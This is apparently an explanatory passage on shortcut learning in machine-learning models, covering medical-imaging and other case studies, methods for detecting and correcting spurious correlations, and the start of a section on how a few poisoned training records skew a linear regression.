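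The failure is well documented, but its cause is unclear. Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders could not remove the winter terms and rerun the model. Lazer and colleagues also point to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches to users. If those changes were the main cause, the model's correlations were sound when it learned them and stopped holding later.

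### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of its models, a list of readable rules, gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to treat as outpatients, asthmatics could have lost the care that lowered their risk.

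Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data two decades later. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, with 46 features for each patient. They used a model that adds up the separate effects of each feature and of a few pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each effect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspect that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

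The rule and the curve show directly that these models used asthma, so no experiment is needed. A logistic regression from the original project had learned the same pattern. That the project's neural networks had learned it is only an inference, based on the reasoning that if the rules had picked it up, the networks surely had as well. Because nobody could check, the project decided against using the networks on patients, although they had been far more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset. The account of intensive care is also hard to confirm from the file, because its 46 features describe the patients' condition and history but not their later treatment.

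External validation might well have missed this flaw. Other hospitals presumably also rushed asthmatics into intensive care, so a model that predicted lower risk for them would have scored well there too.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The most thorough of the older studies also concerns pneumonia, but its model read X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

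The researchers trained a standard image network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together, each time holding out some patients for testing. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
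|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed patients from both hospitals, but within either hospital it was about as good as the model trained on that hospital alone. Its high score came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. A model does better on the mixed set if it gives Mount Sinai's patients higher scores than the NIH's, whatever their lungs look like.

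A short calculation shows how large this gain can be. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray one high score and every NIH X-ray one low score. Let a be the share of pneumonia X-rays that came from Mount Sinai and b the share of the other X-rays that did. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

(1 + a − b)/2

Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH Clinical Center. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without it, so a model that ranked X-rays only by hospital would have an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a model on the actual test set and got 0.861, which is higher than any of the trained networks achieved within a single hospital.

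The joint model's AUC fell from 0.931 on the joint test set to 0.815 at Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval there is wide (0.745 to 0.885), but the drop is too large to be chance. A threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases wrongly flagged about 29% of X-rays without pneumonia in the joint test set and 77% at Indiana. The joint model still had the highest score of the three at Indiana, so pooling the data may have helped a little, but its joint test score overstated how well it would work there.

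To use the hospital as a cue, a network has to recognise it from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The differences between the hospitals' images may come from the equipment, the image processing or the file compression.

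This does not prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital. The best evidence that it did comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how closely hospital and disease were linked. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of the patients. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The last column below shows the result of the formula above for each set.

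| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Tested on both hospitals | Tested on Indiana | Hospital alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. As the rates moved apart, the joint score rose and a wide gap opened between it and the Indiana score. The Indiana scores also seem to fall, but their confidence intervals overlap, so it is less certain that the model got worse there.

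The three institutions differed in other ways that complicate the ordinary comparisons. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The software that labeled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases as positive more readily, for example when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A model could therefore lose accuracy at a different institution without using any shortcut. The drop was statistically significant in only three of five comparisons. The experiment with altered rates is more convincing because the differences between institutions were present in all five of its sets.

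Even within a single hospital, a model could predict pneumonia partly from the department where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right on all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

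### COVID-19 and beer

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Positive cases were scarce, so researchers often took them from one collection and negative cases from another. This is the most extreme form of the Mount Sinai problem, because an image's source then fully determines its label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical detector. Its AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources and about 0.7 on images from other hospitals.

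They then found that the network depended on the lungs, but also on text and left-right markers at the edges of the images and the position of the patient's shoulders. When they used a second network to alter images until a detector classified them as positive or negative, the alterations included changes to the markers. Together with the drop in accuracy, these results make a strong case against detectors trained in this way. X-rays may still contain real signs of COVID-19, and an AUC of 0.7 suggests that the network had learned some of them or something related to them.

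In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict people's diets from knee X-rays, which should not be possible. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a long-running American study of arthritis, whose participants had also filled in questionnaires about their diet. The networks predicted whether a person avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73, and whether they avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63.

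A knee X-ray does not show what a person drinks, so the networks must have used something else that correlates with diet. They likely used the person's sex, background or clinic, all of which can leave traces in an X-ray. The predictions may therefore be accurate for people in the study without showing how beer affects knees. If the networks had predicted something medically plausible, such as future pain, researchers could easily have mistaken the same result for a real finding.

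### Do current models still do this?

Most of these models are old by the standards of the field. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that biased datasets are real but seldom make a modern system useless. Developers usually pretrain today's image networks on huge, varied collections, in which no simple shortcut works for long. They also brighten, crop and recolour training pictures at random, which makes average brightness a poor cue. As evidence, the essay cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier could still recognise cars in a different collection of photographs, although its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%.

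Three studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in subtler forms. In the earliest, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four machines of the same model that perform a new type of scan, sending laser pulses into tissue and recording the resulting sound waves. Each machine left its own traces in the data, from broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy. Even after the researchers corrected patient scans from two of the machines to remove the visible traces, a network could perfectly identify which machine had made a scan. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, it reached an AUC of 0.98.

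Bender and colleagues next trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. They selected the training patients to set how strongly illness correlated with the machine used. When the correlation had a magnitude of 0.5, which would mean 75% ill patients on one machine and 25% on the other if the groups were of equal size, the network did well only on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one. When the correlation was perfect, its output only indicated which machine was used. Networks trained without a correlation worked about equally well on both machines.

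The study is therefore strong evidence that device traces can mislead a diagnosis. But the researchers created the correlation themselves, so the study does not show that any diagnostic model in use has this flaw. The result matters mainly for future studies that pool scans from several clinics. In those studies, the correlation will arise on its own if one clinic treats sicker patients than the others, even if all the clinics buy identical machines.

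Much larger collections of ordinary photographs contain similar traces. A *vision encoder* is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use, for example to classify the image or find similar ones. Researchers had already found that these lists often reveal the camera and the file compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Among some 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera settings attached, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera settings therefore help a little in guessing what a picture shows.

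To test whether networks use such links, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They randomly assigned each category one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its images that received that setting. As the share grew, the network's predictions depended more on the compression. Its accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images with the same artificial link. The network also became better at recognising the make of camera, which had played no part in the experiment, which suggests that it had become more sensitive to faint traces in general.

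In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assembled three training sets of 6.4 million captioned web images each, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than normal, normal or stronger than normal. The network trained on the set with the strongest link was the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising what pictures showed.

This sensitivity probably does only modest harm in ordinary use. In the compression experiment, weak links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the natural link between category and compression in ImageNet is weaker than any the researchers introduced. Randomly altering the training pictures also reduced the sensitivity considerably in some cases, which partly supports the optimistic argument. The sensitivity can even be useful, since it seems to help some encoders tell real photographs from generated ones.

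In keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, cutting in the wrong place can do serious harm, so researchers have built models that mark safe and dangerous areas on the surgeon's screen. In the newest of the three studies, *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) suspected that their own model relied on the equipment to identify these areas. Experienced surgeons mostly keep their instruments in the safe area and point the light there, so the positions of both are good predictors of the safe area in the training images.

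They found 23 short stretches of video in which the instruments moved while the background stayed almost still. From each they chose 50 pairs of frames and compared the model's markings within each pair, using the Dice score, which is 1 when two markings coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The average was 0.87, but in the worst video it was 0.67, and in some frames the predicted safe area grew when an instrument was present. To test the effect of light, they artificially brightened parts of still images. When the extra light fell within the predicted safe area, 5% of the pixels the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe, and another 5% changed to background.

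The lighting test is the stronger of the two because it changes only the cue. In the video test, small changes in the background could explain some of the disagreement. However, retraining provided some further evidence that the instruments matter. Pasting in pictures of real instruments at random places raised the average to 0.91, while pasting in black shapes of the same outline hardly helped. Neither test shows how often the model was wrong, because nobody had marked the correct areas in those video frames and the light was simulated.

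The training and test images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, a far more varied set than the three sources in the X-ray study. This variety did not expose the shortcut, because competent surgeons everywhere hold their instruments and point their lights in much the same way. Protserov and colleagues expect the model to be least reliable for trainees, who need it most, but have not yet tested it on operations by less experienced surgeons.

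## How can reliance on a spurious correlation be found and reduced?

An ordinary test set can miss a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, so finding it requires testing the model on cases where the correlation is weaker, or altering the inputs and checking how the predictions change. Most methods for removing this reliance require information about which training examples break the correlation, which is often hard to get.

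### Testing on other cases

External validation requires data from somewhere else, but no theory about what the shortcut might be. Its main weakness is that it misses shortcuts that work everywhere, as the one involving asthma patients probably would have. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show, by itself, how much of the original accuracy came from shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained some networks on full chest X-rays and others on X-rays with parts blacked out. On test images from the same collection, masked as in training, every network had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On full images from another collection, none did better than 0.72. The networks trained only on the lungs scored 0.53, although they could not have learned a shortcut from the rest of the picture. The unfamiliar surroundings may have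 disrupted their predictions, and the patients and equipment may also have differed.

If testers already suspect a cue, they can group the test cases by label and cue and measure accuracy in each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this for ordinary models in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on the CelebA photographs and 82.5% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. On the training data, the same models were at least 99.9% accurate even in the worst group, because they had memorised its examples.

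This check requires a label for the cue on every test case, and enough of the rare cases to estimate accuracy precisely. In a group of 56 test pictures, for example, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

### Altering the input

Researchers get the clearest evidence that a model relies on a cue by changing only that cue, for example by pasting a watermark onto a picture of a car. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested a network trained on Waterbirds after replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds had caused most of the errors in the worst group.

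Testers can also hide the part of the input that ought to matter. They need to know where the real evidence is, but they don't have to guess the shortcut. Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, looking for five conditions. In some versions of the images they hid the lungs, using either their exact outline or a rectangle around them. In others they kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle.

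Hiding the rectangle removes much of the image. Networks trained and tested on such images still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, the condition with the lowest score. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the angle of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs.

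Blacking out only the exact outline of the lungs leaves some legitimate signs of disease visible, such as an enlarged heart. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the images. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks must have used something else, either a spurious cue or a real sign that doctors do not look for.

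The same test on photographs of the eye gave roughly the results expected from a model without a shortcut. Doctors look for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in its middle. On the 1,345 photographs in the Chákṣu collection, networks had an AUC of 0.68 with full images and 0.78 with only the disc. The AUC fell to 0.58 when the researchers hid the disc, and to 0.44 when they hid a rectangle around it.

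A further experiment cast doubt on that conclusion. A cup that takes up much of the disc is a sign of glaucoma, but a large disc is not. Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in images of eyes with glaucoma but not in images of healthy eyes. The AUC of the networks that saw only the disc rose to 1.0. The cup had not changed, so these networks were apparently responding to the size of the disc. The evidence is not conclusive, because the enlargement also revealed some tissue around the disc that the networks had not seen in training.

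### Why can an explanation map mislead?

An explanation map shows how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which repeatedly hides parts of an image, records how the output changes and divides the change among the parts. Such a map can expose a shortcut that occupies a distinct part of the image. In one X-ray, for example, the map showed that the network treated a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart.

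In the glaucoma photographs, the maps highlighted the optic disc, which is the right region. But suppose one model uses only the size of the disc and another uses only the ratio of cup to disc. Hiding the disc removes both, so it changes the output of both models, while hiding any other part changes the output of neither. Their maps can therefore look identical, although only the ratio is a sign of glaucoma. To tell the models apart, someone has to vary either the size or the ratio while keeping the other fixed.

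Maps are also bad at revealing cues that are spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise, and each map explains only one prediction. Averaging the maps over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore sort the pictures into groups with similar maps. For each picture, they compare the tested model's map with those of two other models, one trained to recognise the suspected attribute and one trained to do the original task on balanced data. They suspect a shortcut where the tested model's map matches the attribute model's in ways that the balanced model's map does not account for. In five datasets, including Waterbirds, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates. The tester still has to name the attribute in advance.

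Other detectors check whether the suspected attribute can be read from the numbers that a network computes internally for each input. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on artificial data with known shortcuts. Three raised an alarm on every clean dataset, while four never raised one, largely because the artificial data lacked the training information they rely on. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. Because three always fired and four never did, this meant that four of the other five had to fire. The weakest shortcut triggered only two of those five, so the rule missed it. Even a correct alarm shows only that the network has recorded the attribute, not that its predictions depend on it.

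### Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

Most of these checks start from a suspected shortcut. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to find shortcuts without suspecting one first. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with a companion sound: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. They then compared each classifier's recall (the share of clips it identified correctly, averaged over target and other clips) with and without the companion sound. Recall was significantly lower without the companion in four of the five cases, falling from 0.85 to 0.58 for liquids. The dog classifier did equally well without the clock, so it had apparently not learned that shortcut.

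Their method of discovery has four steps:

1. Divide each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them and estimate how much each segment matters to the classifier.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a text model extract recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and keep those that appear for at least three of the six audio models.

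The method named laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four learned shortcuts. It missed the fourth, wind in the bird clips, and produced only "continuous sound", which might prompt someone to listen to the clips and notice the wind. It reported no clock for the dog classifier. Some of the concepts were plainly wrong, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. One of the six audio models would have named all four shortcuts on its own, but nobody could have picked it without knowing the answers. Five pairs of sounds, only one of them without a learned shortcut, are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

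An older approach, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to study the horse classifier, is to group similar explanation maps and inspect the groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried it on small datasets in which only ten pictures of each rare kind broke the correlation. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square, but produced no usable groups when the cue was a person's gender. In one version of a set of tissue images, the method picked out a black bar covering part of a few pictures instead of the colour difference between images from two hospitals. Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the groups by hand, even though they knew which cue to look for.

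### Balancing the groups

Once the cue is known, the simplest remedy is to collect data in which it does not predict the label. For the bird classifier, this means photographing more waterbirds on land and more landbirds by water. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same type of network on three versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every background matched the bird, 73.8% when 95% matched and 91.9% when half did.

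Collecting balanced data can be slow or impossible, for instance when the rare cases are patients with an uncommon combination of conditions. Discarding data from the larger groups is easier but wasteful. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 pictures, with 56 in the smallest group, so cutting all four groups to that size would leave 224 pictures and discard more than 95% of the data.

*Reweighting* keeps all the data but gives examples from rare groups more weight in the loss. In the simplified bird example, the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, and shape is right 90% of the time. The two matching groups each make up 47.5% of the pictures, and the two mismatched groups each make up 2.5%. Giving each mismatched picture 19 times the weight of a matching one makes all four groups count equally. In the weighted data, water appears equally often behind waterbirds and landbirds,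 so the background carries no information about the type of bird and the best rule uses shape alone.

| Rule | Accuracy on the original data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 0% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |

Compromises are possible too. Suppose that when the two clues disagree, the model follows shape in a share q of cases and the background in the rest. Its accuracy, in percent, is then

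95 − 5q on the original data, and 90q in the worst group

Each percentage point of average accuracy lost therefore adds 18 points in the worst group. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model, because the shape rule is more accurate only when fewer than 90% of backgrounds match. Someone might also choose the shape rule for fairness, if the worst group consists of people who would otherwise almost always get a wrong answer.

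Reweighting requires a group label for every training example, which means recording both the answer and the cue. It also has little effect on a model that memorises its training data, so developers may need to use a smaller model or train it for less time.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

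min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g is a group, n_g is the number of training examples in it, and the sum runs over those examples. In the bird example, the worst-group error is 100% for the background rule and 10% for the shape rule, so Group DRO selects the shape rule, as reweighting did.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and adjusts it throughout training. When a group has a high loss, its weight grows, so its examples have more influence on the next update to the model. For simple models whose loss is a convex function of the parameters, some fixed set of weights would lead to the same solution. Such a set may not exist for neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

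Sagawa and colleagues compared the three ways of training. Each entry below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting achieved most of the gain in worst-group accuracy on the two sets of pictures. It slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the sentence pairs, apparently because it favored the rarest group too heavily over the others.

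These results depend on preventing the network from memorising its training data. If it fits every example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. After the researchers made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times as strong, Group DRO reached 86.7%, but the penalty did not help by itself, since ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

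Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the groups have to reflect the spurious cue. If the lender defines groups by postcode, for example, the model may still rely on the old product code.

### Working with fewer group labels

*Just Train Twice* uses a model's own mistakes in place of group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a new model to minimise

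λ Σ(loss on examples in E) + Σ(loss on all other examples)

where λ is greater than 1. In the bird example, a first model that follows the background gets exactly the mismatched pictures wrong. With λ = 19, the new model sees four groups of equal weight and learns to follow shape, although nobody has labeled a single background.

In practice, E can be nearly empty if the first model trains for so long that it memorises the exceptions. E can also fill up with blurred or mislabeled pictures, which would then gain influence over the new model. The results therefore depend heavily on the length of the first training run and the value of λ. Liu and colleagues chose both using a small validation set with group labels, which they found to be essential. Over four image and text tasks, their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.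 The gain closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

Retraining only the network's last layer may be enough. This layer combines features that the earlier layers have computed, and a network that relies on backgrounds may still have computed good features for birds. The experiment with grey backgrounds supports this idea. A network trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on normal pictures, but 94% when the backgrounds were grey. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression, which takes minutes. Only the small set needs group labels, but its pictures should be ones that the network did not see in its original training.

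This seems to conflict with the finding of Shah and colleagues that networks ignored a vehicle when a digit also predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also found a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the digit always predicted the label. They then fitted a logistic regression to the network's features. The regression could recover the harder half of the picture well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but could do so with vehicles only if the easy digit sometimes didn't match the label in training. So a network can compute a feature and barely use it, but an extreme enough shortcut may stop it from learning the feature properly.

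Useful features can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

### Looking for what stays the same

*Invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses *environments* instead of groups. An environment is a part of the data with its own source, such as one hospital or one year. The method looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. It assumes that the causal relation is the same everywhere while the spurious one varies (Müller and Berens, 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*).

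Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures in one collection and 80% in another. A water background then makes the odds of a waterbird 19 to 1 in the first collection and 4 to 1 in the second, while a waterbird's shape makes them 9 to 1 in both. No single estimate of the odds based on the background is right for both collections, so the method can discard the background. If the background matched in 95% of pictures in both collections, it would appear as stable as shape and the method would keep it.

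The method requires the developer to know which environment each example came from, but not what the spurious cue is. The cue's reliability must also differ between environments. The method could discard a genuine sign of disease if one hospital's equipment shows it less clearly.

### How do the methods compare in independent tests?

Researchers usually test a new method on data with plenty of labeled rare cases, but Delzer and Bender used much harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. The cue matched the label in 98% of cases in one or both classes, which left eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each rare group. The exception was a set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which size was naturally correlated with maturity and the smallest group had 93 training images.

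Of the five correction methods compared, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most successful overall. It alters each picture just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the training set gains a picture of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. The method works without group labels but requires a reliable teacher.

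The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of their tests. The four methods that use group labels had the true ones in these runs.

| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
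| Cancer in tissue; hospital (both classes skewed) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital (one class skewed) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicle maturity; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

There are reasons to be cautious about this ranking. Bender helped to develop the counterfactual method, and its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse pictures that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, which left little error to correct. Developers normally use group DRO from the beginning of training, but here it started from a network that had already learned the shortcut. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that these choices probably held both methods back. On the follicles, where the rare groups were larger, last-layer retraining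 gave the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

Developers can hardly choose a model's settings reliably when the validation set has very few rare cases. If it has only two pictures from a rare group, a model that recognises half of that group has a one in four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such models would look perfect on the group. Delzer and Bender often found that the settings with the best validation score were not the best on the test data. When they replaced the true group labels with labels from clustered explanation maps, the results usually got worse.

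Müller and Berens, who had far more data, trained networks on digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans with a cue that matched the label 95% of the time, then reversed the correlation in the test data. The cues were line thickness for the digits, the patient's sex for the X-rays and artificial image noise for the retinal scans. "Rebalancing" in the table means showing the network rare combinations of cue and label more often. The method in the last column adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the features used for the diagnosis and those used to recognise the cue.

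| AUC with the correlation reversed | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Rebalancing and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Retinal scans | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance. The penalty clearly helped only on the retinal scans, and even there the results for rebalancing varied widely between training runs. Without rebalancing, the penalty raised the AUC on the chest X-rays only from 0.46 to 0.49. Rebalancing also raised the AUC on the original X-ray test set, where sex and disease were less strongly linked than in training, from 0.79 to 0.88. So correction does not always reduce average performance, but it does when the shortcut is as predictive in the test data as it was in the training data.

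Müller and Berens also checked whether the features used for the diagnosis still contained the cue. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still use these features to tell the patient's sex 67% of the time and whether a retinal scan had the artificial noise 80% of the time. Adding the penalty reduced both figures to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A rebalanced network can thus perform well while retaining information about the cue. That may be harmless, but the shortcut could return if someone later retrains the last layer on unbalanced data.

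Neither of these studies tested Just Train Twice or invariant risk minimisation. Earlier comparisons give some reason to doubt that elaborate methods are worth the extra effort. Delzer and Bender cite several, including a 2021 study by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, and report that ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting or discarding data, when carefully tuned, could compete with more complex techniques.

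These results suggest that a new method should have to beat well-tuned rebalancing before anyone adopts it. Ordinary training can still fail when there is a strong shortcut. On the chest X-rays with the correlation reversed, it did no better than guessing. For a developer with a limited budget, labeling a few hundred more of the rare cases is probably a better investment than a more sophisticated training method, because those cases can be used for training, choosing the settings and checking the result.

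## How can a few false records distort a whole predictive model?

An availability attack raises a model's overall error. An attacker can sometimes do this with as little as 2% of the training data, because some records influence a model far more than others. The reason is easiest to see in a straight-line model.

### Twenty false records and a straight line

Suppose a clean training set has 1,000 records, each with one feature x and a number y to predict. There are 100 records at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.2 and so on up to x = 1, and y equals x in all of them. The model is a line through the origin, y = bx. Least squares picks the slope b that gives the smallest sum of squared errors, which is

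b = Σxy / Σx²

Σxy and Σx² are both 385 here, so the slope is 1. Suppose an attacker adds twenty false records at (1, 0). These records leave Σxy unchanged but add 20 to Σx², so the slope falls to 385/405, or about 0.951. Twenty false records at (0.1, 0) would add only 0.2 to Σx², and the slope would stay above 0.999.

The records at (0.1, 0) do less harm partly because they are closer to the true line, but that is not the only reason. In general, m false records at (x, y) change the slope by

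m·x·(y − x) / (385 + m·x²)

The term y − x is the vertical distance from the clean line, and the formula multiplies it by x. Twenty records at (0.1, −0.9) are as far below the line as twenty at (1, 0), but they lower the slope by only 0.005, about a tenth as much. Statisticians say the records at x = 1 have more *leverage*. A record has high leverage when its features are far from those of most other records or, for a line that must pass through the origin, far from zero.

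Leverage has no upper limit unless the feature has a limited range. A single false record at (100, 0) would reduce the slope to 0.04. Most of the studies below therefore scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker choose any value in that range.

The false records at (1, 0) also distort predictions well beyond x = 1. The line has only one slope, so every prediction is now about 5% too low. A flexible model that fitted each value of x separately would predict 0.83 at x = 1, the average of 100 correct values of 1 and twenty false values of 0, and would still be right everywhere else.

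### How does an attacker find the worst records?

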